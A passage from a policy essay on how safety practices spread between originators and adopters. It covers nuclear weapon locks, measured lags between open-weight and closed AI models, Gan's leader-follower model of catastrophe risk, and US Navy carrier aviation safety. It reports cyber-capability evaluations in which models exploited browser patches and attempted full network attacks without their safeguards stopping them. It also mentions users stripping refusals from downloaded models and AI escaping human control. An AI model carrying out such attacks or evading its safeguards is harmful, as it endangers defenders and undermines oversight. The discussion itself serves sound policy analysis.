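Civilian nuclear safety was easier to share. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn and the United States as eager to resume the scientific ties that the revolution of 1949 had broken. According to the American Foreign Service Association, the United States began helping China in 1981 to build its civilian nuclear safety regulation almost from scratch. By the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or years in the United States on training and research. These long stays could pass on tacit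 knowledge, and they involved power stations rather than warheads.

American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began to cooperate in the 1990s, mainly on protecting and keeping track of nuclear material. That programme ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed, and the two countries opened a joint training centre near Beijing in 2016. In *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress described continuing successes during the Covid-19 pandemic, despite disputes over trade and the South China Sea. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation in this field. Experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

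After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon, and they debated whether to offer Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks used on American weapons. Sanger and Broad reported that some officials feared, as they had with China, that sharing the technology would reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American device could contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their arsenal. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan says it has developed its own coded locks.

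### Why complex devices are harder to share

Listeners can learn from a speech that a lock is possible and what it should do. To build one that a skilled thief cannot bypass, engineers must know where to put it in the warhead, which circuits to protect and how the parts will age in storage. Much of this is tacit knowledge from years of work on real weapons. Teaching it involves long visits and frank discussion of particular designs. The country giving help may reveal how its own weapons work, and the country receiving it may expose weaknesses or let in a saboteur.

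Experience with Russia suggests that scientists can sometimes overcome this distrust. American and Soviet specialists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988, and the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. A 1994 agreement allowed the two sides to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads. They could do this partly because their scientists had come to know each other.

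By then Russia was also short of money and on much better terms with Washington than the Soviet Union had been in 1962, so personal trust was not the only cause. In the other cases, officials had to consider whether installing a lock would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the United States to help countries such as Pakistan acquire or manufacture nuclear weapons. There are too few cases to separate these causes neatly. Still, Ding's explanation accounts well for American policy towards China, where civilian safety training went ahead but help with warhead locks did not.

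### Whether safer weapons encourage risk

Some critics object that safety assistance can make nuclear weapons more attractive. A government considering a nuclear programme might expect help once it had succeeded, and one that already had weapons might deploy them more freely. Pakistan, for example, has reportedly kept warheads separate from missiles in peacetime. If its commanders trusted their locks, they might store complete weapons with front-line units, which could make theft or hasty use more likely. American history gives this objection some support, because coded locks called permissive action links (PALs) made it politically easier to keep nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe.

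Supporters of assistance reply that governments seek nuclear weapons mainly for security and prestige, and that help with locks years later is unlikely to affect the decision. Once a country has the weapons, refusing to help will not remove them and may leave them easier to steal or misuse. The donor can also choose assistance that does not encourage deployment, such as better guards and storage. This reply is convincing for the Soviet Union, which already had a large arsenal ready for use when McNaughton gave his speech, but weaker for a country that keeps its weapons disassembled partly because it has no reliable locks.

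Hedlin's proposal carries a similar risk. Tens of billions of dollars in federal payments would make open-weight models more capable as well as safer. If users later found a way to remove the protections, the subsidy would have helped spread that capability. This risk is smaller if Chinese developers would have released equally capable models anyway.

### What rivals show that allies cannot

Allies usually want each other to be stronger, so they may share equipment, training and safety habits together, as the British and Japanese navies did when they exchanged knowledge of carriers in the early 1920s. When a safety practice spreads this way, it is hard to know whether it would have spread on its own. The United States, by contrast, did not want to make Soviet weapons more effective, and Soviet officials had no reason to take American advice on trust. The American disclosure of permissive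 action links (PALs) to the Soviet Union in 1962 shows that fear of an accident can be enough to make a country share a safety idea with its enemy. The Chinese and Pakistani cases show that the same fear may not be enough for a complex device.

For AI, this supports publishing safety methods more than it supports joint engineering by American and Chinese companies. A rival can easily copy a rule that dangerous tests must run on computers without an internet connection. Learning to filter training data without damaging a model takes more practice, and a company that taught the method in person might reveal how it trains its best models. Ding is studying how international cooperation affected China's management of risks in nuclear power, synthetic biology and space technology, according to Schmidt Sciences, which funds the project. That work may show whether the pattern holds outside nuclear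 weapons.

Open-weight models make safeguards easier to transfer, because a developer can release a model with the safeguards built in, without sending engineers to install them. But many AI safeguards don't give adopters the same reason to keep them that governments have to keep permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons. Governments have good reason to leave PALs in place because the locks give them more control over their own officers. A refusal built into a downloaded model restricts the person who controls the copy, and that person may want to remove it.

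## The view that an originator's lead buys time

Even if no adopter copies or keeps any of the originator's precautions, a careless developer usually gets a dangerous capability some months after a careful one first has it. In that time, software companies can fix the flaws that a model would exploit, and researchers can learn how to control stronger systems. The value of the lead depends on how long it lasts and whether anyone uses it.

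### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She argues that trying to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely would fail and would also damage freedom.

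Toner's reason is that each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but once one developer has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government might therefore be able to limit who builds the largest systems, but it has much less chance of limiting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, because more people can afford it every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

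Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, arguing that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications as well as harmful ones. They urged societies to also work on reducing the harm AI does once it has spread.

Toner's suggestions for using the buffer include teaching operators of critical infrastructure about coming attacks, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as rough ideas from a non-expert in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The view's main attraction is that none of these measures requires the cooperation of the people who will later misuse the technology.

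Developers can lengthen the buffer in two ways. They can delay a capability's wide release, as they do when they keep their newest models closed. They can also forecast the capability earlier, because the buffer starts with a clear forecast, which may come before any model has the ability. An originator's tests are therefore useful even if nobody copies them. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, it also told hospitals and banks what kind of attack to expect later from other developers' models.

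Hospitals and banks may still be slow to act on the warning. Defenders are adopters too, and a water company with old equipment and two IT staff may lack the adoption capacity to change its systems within a few months. Repairs can also help attackers at first, because a fix shows where the flaw was and users remain exposed until they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report in which researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

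Toner accepts that adaptation may not be enough. She is pessimistic about how societies would fare if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, and she notes that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that a buffer would help against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long adapted to people misusing dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than humans.

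### How long the lag is

Recent estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models range from about two months to ten, mostly because they measure different things. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 separate tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it.

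AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled partway through an attack lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured through most of 2025, but it may since have stopped narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached that figure in October 2026 by comparing GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of cyber tests compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

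A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in what the models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In July 2026 it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into attacks. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. But Kimi K3 did complete the full network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

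Measures of general ability give shorter lags. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each major open-weight model's release for download and the day a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

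The 64 days are the more useful number for judging a buffer, because that is how long defenders had between the first public model at that level and the first one anyone could download. But the figure measures general ability, and hacking may differ. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks, one of the abilities defenders worry about most, before release. The model's lag in hacking could therefore be longer than its lag in other abilities.

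Other general measures fall between these figures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for models released since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. Estimates also depend on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

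All these comparisons date closed models from their public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the originator's lead is longer than it looks, but outsiders gain nothing from the extra weeks unless the originator warns them or gives them early access.

The buffer now applies to a much higher level of skill. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, so with a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would reach this level between mid-March and mid-June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its figure could not show whether open-weight developers would repeat the large jumps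 that closed models had made in April.

### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

Toner's buffer gives outsiders time to build defences. A lead could also give the originator time to learn how to make AI systems safe, which matters most for the loss-of-control risks that Toner sets aside. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this possibility mathematically. The paper is mainly about when two rival countries could sustain an agreement to pause AI development, but its model also shows how much a lead is worth without an agreement.

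The leader in the model corresponds to an originator, and the follower is a rival country that partly re-creates the technology and partly learns from the leader. Gan places both on a scale that runs from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If *F* is the leader's position and *B* the follower's, then while the follower is behind:

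follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (*F* − *B*)

The second term is diffusion. Each month the follower closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap by picking up what the leader has already worked out. The follower's own research speeds up as it gains computing power and better models to help.

In Gan's illustrative example, the follower starts six months behind and δ is about 10.6 per cent a month, so diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, it closes about 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

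Gan calculated the 81 per cent from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured it. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the simplified version, with the same catch-up time, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent.

A second equation gives the hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, provided none has happened yet:

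hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using AI of a given capability, and *k* is the danger of moving to more capable systems whose properties nobody yet knows. Both depend on the level of capability. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. When *S* is zero, the last factor is 1 and the full danger remains. Each additional unit of *S* divides the danger by about 2.7, at the present level of capability and at all later ones.

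In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 units, which multiplies the leader's hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Gan assumes that the follower learns half as fast, so it gains about 0.52 units in the same year, which multiplies its hazard by about 0.60. If systems of a given capability would carry a 1 per cent monthly chance of catastrophe without this research, the leader could run them at 0.36 per cent and the follower at 0.60 per cent. The follower needs two years to reach 0.36 per cent, by which time the leader is at about 0.13 per cent.

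### Why a safer leader can mean more total risk

In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 per cent when both countries race at full speed. If the leader stops for 12 months and spends them on safety research while the follower carries on, the chance drops to 29 per cent. If the leader stops for the same 12 months but gives all its computing power to customers and does no safety research, the chance drops only to 71 per cent.

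Some rules that would make the leader safer if it had no rival raise the global chance of catastrophe when a follower is racing. One slows the leader's development just enough to keep its monthly risk under a ceiling, and moves the freed computing power into safety research. Another requires the leader's researchers to work with a model from several months earlier. Without a rival, the ceiling would cut the leader's chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the delay would cut it to 68. With the follower racing, the ceiling raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent, and the delay raises it to 87.

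This happens because both rules slow the leader late in the process, when its systems are already very capable, and the follower catches up during those months. The world then has two sets of highly dangerous systems for longer, one of them in a country that knows less about safety. Under the risk ceiling, the leader's contribution to the global figure falls from 67 to 49 percentage points, but the follower's rises from 13 to 47.

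Other forms of caution avoid this. If the leader limits capability research to 5 per cent of its computing power throughout and gives 25 per cent to safety, the delay is spread over the whole period and the global figure is 41 per cent. If it keeps racing but raises safety research to 25 per cent by taking computing power from its customers, the figure is 57 per cent. Halving the rate of diffusion would also help. The leader could then pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead, which would lower the figure for its longest pause from 29 to 18 per cent.

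These results depend heavily on Gan's baseline assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale removes the danger for both, for example through some defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the follower's development remains dangerous after the leader has finished. A full-speed race then carries a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader's 12-month pause for safety research reduces it only to 94 per cent.

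In Gan's safety-spillover scenario, which starts from this less favourable case, the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress in addition to what it learns itself. If the leader pauses, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 94 to 47 per cent. In a full-speed race, it lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the leader has had little time to learn anything worth passing on. If the follower instead did enough safety research of its own to learn as fast as the leader, the chance with the pause would be 62 per cent. A lead can therefore be enough by itself if the leader can use its victory to make the follower safe. Otherwise, the argument that a lead buys enough time also depends on safety practices spreading.

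Gan describes the numbers as a scenario and does not claim to estimate real risks. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe for a leader without a rival comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. The model's follower keeps to a fixed path whatever the leader does. The hazard equation may overstate the benefit of safety research, because it assumes that everything learned from weaker systems protects equally well against stronger ones. If new kinds of system brought new kinds of failure, a year's lead would help less than the factor of 0.36 implies. The model also omits the defences that Toner has in mind, which could make a lead worth more.

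A more capable follower shortens the time available. A follower that was also six months behind, but had the leader's computing power and did not need to copy, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. An originator's lead therefore gives it the least time against the adopters most likely to overtake it.

### Where the three views part

All sides can agree that adopters will keep a precaution that makes the product work better, but they disagree about how many precautions do. A company using an AI agent wants it to stay within its assigned task, so training agents to do this may spread without persuasion. But refusals and customer monitoring burden the adopter and mostly protect outsiders. If most frontier safety practices are like these, the case for leaving safety to the adopter is weak, and good practice is unlikely to spread by example.

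People also disagree about whether safety practices need personal contact to spread. If written guidance is enough, a rival can learn safety methods from published papers, and Gan's assumption that a follower adopts half of what the leader learns looks plausible. But if the important part is tacit knowledge, as it was with warhead locks, rivals will learn it slowly or not at all. Building defences at home doesn't require contact with the rival.

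It is unclear how far contract terms can bind a strong adopter. An originator can cut off a customer who breaks a contract, but a customer that can build its own model, or is content with an open-weight one, can leave first. Agreements between governments have a similar problem. In Gan's main example, two countries will pay for the monitoring that a joint pause requires only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up in secret. The follower would need 12 months at the start, but growing computing power shortens this time, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, an agreement is never worthwhile at that monitoring cost, but one would be possible at half the cost.

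The length of the lag matters most to those who rely on it to buy time. Sixty-four days may be long enough to patch a browser. But a utility that needs two years to replace its control systems would get little protection even from a ten-month lag, unless someone had forecast the threat early enough for the work to start before the first dangerous model appeared.

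## Carrier aviation from Britain to the United States and Japan

Navies have copied one another's aircraft carriers for about a century, and the US Navy counted its crashes. Carriers therefore provide a much longer record than AI does of what happens to safety when a technology spreads. Britain built the first carriers at the end of the First World War, and after the Second it invented the equipment that made flying jets from them practical. Both times, the US Navy adopted the British ideas and used them on a larger scale. The jet-age equipment reached the US Navy within about four years, but the Navy was slower to adopt standard flying procedures, even though the US Air Force already had them.

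### How Britain lost its first lead

In late 1917 the British navy, then the world leader in carriers, sent the United States the design of its first ship planned as a carrier from the start. By the Second World War, the British navy had fallen behind the American and Japanese navies. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, attributes much of this to who controlled the aircraft.

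When Britain created the Royal Air Force in 1918, the new service took over the navy's aircraft and its experienced pilots. Air force officers won promotion by supporting long-range bombing, so ambitious pilots avoided maritime work. The air force also opposed putting more aircraft on carriers, because the money would come out of the same limited budget as its own planes. The navy had to keep its early carriers, which were designed before anyone understood how to sustain flying operations at sea. These ships carried few aircraft, and British officers kept treating aircraft mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns.

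The US Navy kept its own aircraft. Its Bureau of Aeronautics, created in 1921, had money for better engines and for arresting gear, the wires that stop a landing plane. A 1925 law required carrier captains to be aviators, which gave young pilots a route to promotion. Officers at the Naval War College learned from war games that the number of planes in the air mattered most and that striking first gave an advantage. One of them, Captain Joseph Reeves, went to the experimental carrier Langley in 1925 and worked out how to launch and land more planes.

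British instructors helped the Japanese navy in the early 1920s. Like the US Navy, it kept control of its own aircraft, and van Tol thinks this probably spared both navies Britain's difficulties.

Both navies accepted considerable danger as they learned. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, knowingly accepted heavy damage to aircraft in peacetime so that crews could learn what was possible. The Japanese navy tolerated many training casualties for the same reason. Both navies set their own level of risk, which fits the view that the adopting organisation decides. However, Van Tol gives no British accident figures, so it is unclear whether the British were any safer.

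### Three inventions for the jet age

The US Navy ended the Second World War with by far the largest carrier force, but the next important ideas came from Britain. *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) traces them to a committee of senior British naval officers who met in the winter of 1944–45. The committee concluded that most future carrier aircraft would be jets and that carriers would have to change to suit them. Jets landed faster than propeller planes, and their pilots needed engine power right down to the deck. Jets also gathered speed slowly, so they would need a catapult to take off, and they burned fuel quickly, which left a pilot little time to try again after a failed approach.

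American officers were busy trying to show that carriers could launch nuclear bombers, and fighting the new US Air Force for a share of that mission. The Naval War College and the Bureau of Aeronautics had served the Navy well between the wars, but they lost influence after 1945, according to *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011). An organisation's capacity to innovate can evidently decline within a few years, even when it is rich and has just won a war.

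A disaster off Korea in 1950 showed how dangerous jets could be for an unprepared carrier force. Rubel (2010), in *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets*, recounts how staff officers planned to move 64 Panther jets from a departing carrier to one that had just arrived. The weather was bad at the airfields ashore, heavy seas were pitching the decks, and the jets began to run out of fuel. The crews had to land them anyway and wrecked a number of them.

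The first British solution was to remove the jets' wheels and land them on their bellies, on a rubber deck laid over inflated tubes. The test pilot Eric Brown nearly died in the first manned landing, in December 1947, but he later made many successful ones, including some at sea. The rubber deck worked, but it left very little room to line up other planes for the catapult at the front of the ship. On 7 August 1951 Captain Dennis Cambell chaired a meeting to look for a deck that could take aircraft with or without wheels, and he presented a different idea.

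A carrier's landing area used to run straight down the ship towards the planes parked at the front. A landing plane lowered a hook to catch one of several wires stretched across the deck. If the hook missed them all, the plane ran into a barrier or, if it got past that, into the parked aircraft. Cambell proposed an angled deck, with the landing strip turned a few degrees to the left so that it ended over open water. A pilot who missed the wires could then accelerate, take off and try again. Lewis Boddington, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, helped to develop the idea after the meeting.

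The steam catapult replaced the hydraulic catapult, in which fluid pushed a piston a short distance and wire rope running over pulleys turned this into a longer, faster pull on the plane. The rope could snap under a heavy load. In the British design, steam from the ship's boilers pushes a piston along a cylinder with a slot along the top. A hook on the piston sticks up through the slot and pulls the plane directly. The catapult can therefore bring a heavy jet to flying speed before the jet reaches the end of the deck.

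The mirror landing sight helped pilots judge their descent. Lieutenant Commander Nicholas Goodhart, who worked under Cambell, devised it in the summer of 1951. A lamp at the stern shone into a stabilised mirror beside the landing strip, and the approaching pilot saw the reflection as a ball of light. If the ball stayed in the middle of the mirror, the plane was descending at the correct angle. Pilots had previously relied on a landing signal officer, who stood on the deck and waved paddles.

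### From the 1951 meetings to USS Forrestal

Cambell described the angled deck to a visiting group of American naval officers in September 1951. He later recalled that they said very little but "exchanged significant looks". Eric Brown had joined the US Navy's test pilots at Patuxent River, Maryland, that summer, with orders to brief them on the idea. The pilots were not persuaded at once, because Brown was proposing an angle of only four degrees, which would have sharply limited the number of aircraft on deck during flying. They decided to test the idea when somebody increased the angle to eight degrees.

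In the spring of 1952 the US Navy painted an angled strip on the straight deck of the carrier Midway. The results were so promising that late that summer it began rebuilding another carrier, Antietam, with a real angled deck. Trials at sea succeeded in January 1953, and an air group then spent just over two months off Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, learning to use the new layout. One of its squadron commanders, Harold Buell, remembered landing a jet on it as "sheer bliss". The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics had considered an angled deck in the 1930s for a proposed ship that was half cruiser and half carrier, and the Navy took up the idea once jets gave it a pressing reason.

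The steam catapult met more resistance. The bureau's engineers knew about it but ranked it third, behind their own explosive-driven and hydraulic designs. They argued that drawing steam from the boilers would slow the ship and leave too long a gap between launches. British engineers had worried about the same things. The designers of the American explosive catapult could not produce the gas safely at the right rate or seal the slot behind the moving piston.

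Rear Admiral Apollo Soucek, the senior US naval aviator at the embassy in London, suggested that the United States pay for a demonstration. The British had built an experimental steam catapult on top of the deck of HMS Perseus, a former carrier, and in January 1952 the ship arrived at the Philadelphia naval shipyard. The trials went very well. Captain Sheldon Brown of the Bureau of Aeronautics still doubted that the catapult would survive on an American carrier, because Perseus used steam at 350 pounds per square inch and American ships produced it at 600, but it worked at the higher pressure too. Admiral William Fechteler, the head of the Navy, made the bureau adopt it.

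Even then, some of the engineers expected that their own designs would eventually prove better. In 1959 the bureau was still studying an internal-combustion catapult for the nuclear-powered carrier Enterprise, because its engineers did not like launches to depend so heavily on a ship's steam plant.

The mirror sight reached the United States through Donald Engen, an American exchange officer at the British test pilots' school. He tried it at Farnborough and then at sea in 1953, and sent home enthusiastic reports. The Navy had one fully operating on the carrier Bennington by the summer of 1955. On 1 October that year it commissioned USS Forrestal, a very large carrier. Its designers had drawn it with a straight deck, but shipbuilders added an angled deck and steam catapults during construction.

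### Why the equipment crossed so quickly

Hone and colleagues attribute the speed of the transfer mainly to personal contact. The two navies had worked closely during the war. By November 1944 an American training scheme was supplying 44 per cent of the pilots the British navy needed, and many of them flew American planes. After the war the navies exchanged test pilots and technical drawings, and the British kept liaison officers in the Bureau of Aeronautics. Friendships helped too. James Russell, who headed the bureau in 1955, was a good friend of Cambell's.

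The earlier history of the same two navies supports this explanation. They shared information as allies in the First World War, largely stopped between the wars, when they were competitors and hid their advances from each other, and began sharing again in the winter of 1940–41. The case therefore provides only limited evidence about rivals.

The catapult engineers, though, had known about the British work for years and changed their minds only after the Perseus trials. By then they also had little choice, because the Navy was about to start production of the A-3 Skywarrior, a heavy nuclear bomber that its best hydraulic catapult could not launch. Hone and colleagues judge that nearly the whole postwar programme of naval aircraft faced collapse without much more powerful catapults.

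All three inventions improved performance as well as safety. The steam catapult let carriers launch heavier aircraft, and the angled deck and mirror sight made it practical to operate fast jets from a ship. Navies therefore had reason to adopt them even apart from protecting pilots. Their rapid spread is good evidence that adopters take up precautions that improve the product, but weak evidence about whether they will take up refusal training or customer monitoring, which mostly protect outsiders.

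### Standard procedures took longer

A new deck did not change how squadrons trained their pilots. Robert Dunn, a retired vice admiral who flew in the 1950s and later commanded the Naval Safety Center, describes the old system in *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011). A pilot new to an aircraft often read the handbook, showed he could find the controls blindfolded, was told how to start the engine and took off. Squadrons had written procedures, but these changed with every new commander or operations officer. In the Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript*, Dunn recalls that, as his introduction to squadron life, his operations officer told him to take off and meet him over a bridge at 5,000 feet, then dived at him out of the sun to see how he would cope.

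Pilots had got away with this informality in propeller planes, whose controls and speeds were similar to one another. Jets were faster and more complicated, and habits from the older planes could be fatal. According to Rubel, most of the Navy's accidents during the change to jets involved crew error, though poor aircraft design often contributed.

The Air Force responded to its own rise in accidents sooner than the Navy did. It set up a flight safety directorate with 525 staff and punished crews when investigators found them at fault. The Navy's first attempt at a flight safety agency had 25 people. A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Dunn's *Gear Up, Mishaps Down* links the Navy's early resistance to Air Force safety procedures to a "not invented here" culture. Rubel adds that a bitter quarrel between the two services in the late 1940s left naval aviators unwilling to regard Air Force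 methods as suitable for them.

Pilots also had professional reasons to object. The Navy expected its officers to be self-reliant, and some aviators feared that standard procedures would make them worse at improvising in an emergency or in combat. Rubel thinks the hardest part was giving up old skills, because pilots associated those skills with being good at their job. An experienced AI engineer who trusts personal judgement over a checklist might feel similarly.

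The Navy began to change in 1953, when a Marine Corps transport plane crashed in Florida, killing 40 of the 42 officer trainees on board and five of the six crew. Captain James Flatley, who had just taken charge of the Navy's aviation safety office, responded with a highly critical 64-page report to the head of the Navy. The reforms of this period included formal training for squadron safety officers, better accident investigations and a magazine in which crews could read about other people's mistakes.

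In December 1957 Vice Admiral Robert Goldthwaite, the chief of naval air training, compared the Navy's record with the Air Force's. The Air Force had introduced its latest fighters with carefully organised training, while the Navy had let pilots learn its new jets with little supervision and had done much worse. Three months later the Navy approved replacement air groups, units that taught pilots and mechanics to handle a particular aircraft before they joined a squadron. Pilots went through instrument training, classroom lessons and a simulator before their first flight in the new type. The Navy had used a similar system in the Second World War but dropped it soon afterwards.

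The new training units exposed disagreements about how to fly. Pilots of the A-4 jet reportedly landed with their speed brakes open in one fleet and closed in the other. Vice Admiral Robert Pirie, who was in charge of naval aviation in Washington, decided that there must be one best way to do each task. His own staff were experienced aviators, but he asked pilots who were currently flying the aircraft to write the instructions. In May 1961 the Navy made the result official as Naval Aviation Training and Operations Procedures Standardization, or NATOPS. Within a year it had issued manuals for 47 aircraft, and in each one it invited readers to suggest corrections.

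Dunn reports that the first evaluators who checked squadrons against the manuals had taken the Air Force's own course in standardisation and brought back its methods in modified form. This safety practice did spread from the Air Force to the Navy, but the Air Force had been using it for many years by then, and the Navy had to send people to learn it and let its own pilots rewrite the details. Organisations that adopt an AI company's published testing procedures may need similar help, and may be more willing to follow rules they helped write.

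Parts of the reform did not spread even within the Navy. The Atlantic Fleet, but not the Pacific Fleet, began replacing squadron members one at a time so that no squadron lost most of its experienced pilots at once. Asked about recent ship collisions during his talk at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, Dunn suggested that the Navy's surface fleet could learn a lot from its aviators. He thought the surface fleet still treated a commanding officer as someone nobody should question.

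### Which changes reduced accidents

The US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew in 1954, including losses in flying from land as well as from carriers (Rubel; Dunn). The accident rate has since fallen to about one major mishap per 100,000 flight hours. The dates below, from Dunn, Rubel, and Hone and colleagues, help show which changes could have caused which part of the fall.

| Period | Changes in the US Navy | Accident record |
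|---|---|---|
| 1953–54 | Trials of the angled deck on Antietam; Flatley's safety report | Almost 55 major mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in 1954 |
| Fiscal year 1956 | Mirror sight working on Bennington; Forrestal enters service | 33.5 per 100,000 flight hours; 574 aircraft destroyed and 406 people killed |
| 1958–63 | Replacement air groups from 1958; NATOPS from 1961 | Rate falls by more than half over the six years |
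| Late 1980s | F/A-18 Hornet reaches the fleet in large numbers | Rate reaches the Air Force's level |

The Navy's accident rate fell by about 39 per cent between 1954 and fiscal year 1956, before it had either replacement air groups or NATOPS. The British equipment probably helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Dunn estimates that about 80 per cent of naval flying was not from carriers. If carriers accounted for the other 20 per cent of flight hours, their accident rate would have had to fall by more than 100 per 100,000 hours to produce the overall improvement alone. Rubel says that carrier jets had far more accidents than average, so such a drop is possible, but it is hard to believe in so short a time, when the Navy was still fitting the new equipment to its ships. The reforms that followed Flatley's report may account for some of the rest.

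The evidence for procedures is stronger in the second fall. NATOPS cannot have caused any of the improvement before May 1961, more than halfway through the six years, but the replacement air groups started in 1958 and had an effect almost at once. In fiscal year 1959, 1 in 24 of the pilots they had trained had an accident in which pilot error played a part, compared with 1 in 9 of those trained by their squadrons. If training caused the whole difference, training every pilot in the replacement air groups would have cut such accidents by about 62 per cent.

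That figure is probably too high, because it is based on the number of pilots and not the hours they flew. Some graduates of the new programme must have joined their squadrons partway through the year and so had less time in which to crash. Dunn also lists better maintenance, medical support, leadership and aircraft, the angled deck and the mirror sight as possible causes, but he considers replacement training and NATOPS central. The comparison of pilots is good evidence for replacement training, but the evidence for NATOPS is mostly that accidents continued to fall after the Navy introduced it.

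Rubel argues that the Navy's transition to jets lasted until the late 1980s, when its accident rate finally fell to the Air Force's level. Between 1949 and 1988 the Navy and Marine Corps lost almost 12,000 aircraft of all types and more than 8,500 crew. Of the 1,261 F-8 Crusader fighters built, 1,106 were in mishaps. Rubel blames difficult aircraft and a culture that changed more than a decade after the technology did.

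Matching the Air Force is a demanding test, because landing on a pitching deck is harder than landing on a runway, so a navy with equally good procedures might still have more accidents. But Rubel's longer timescale is a useful correction to Dunn's six years, since naval aviation remained dangerous long after 1963.

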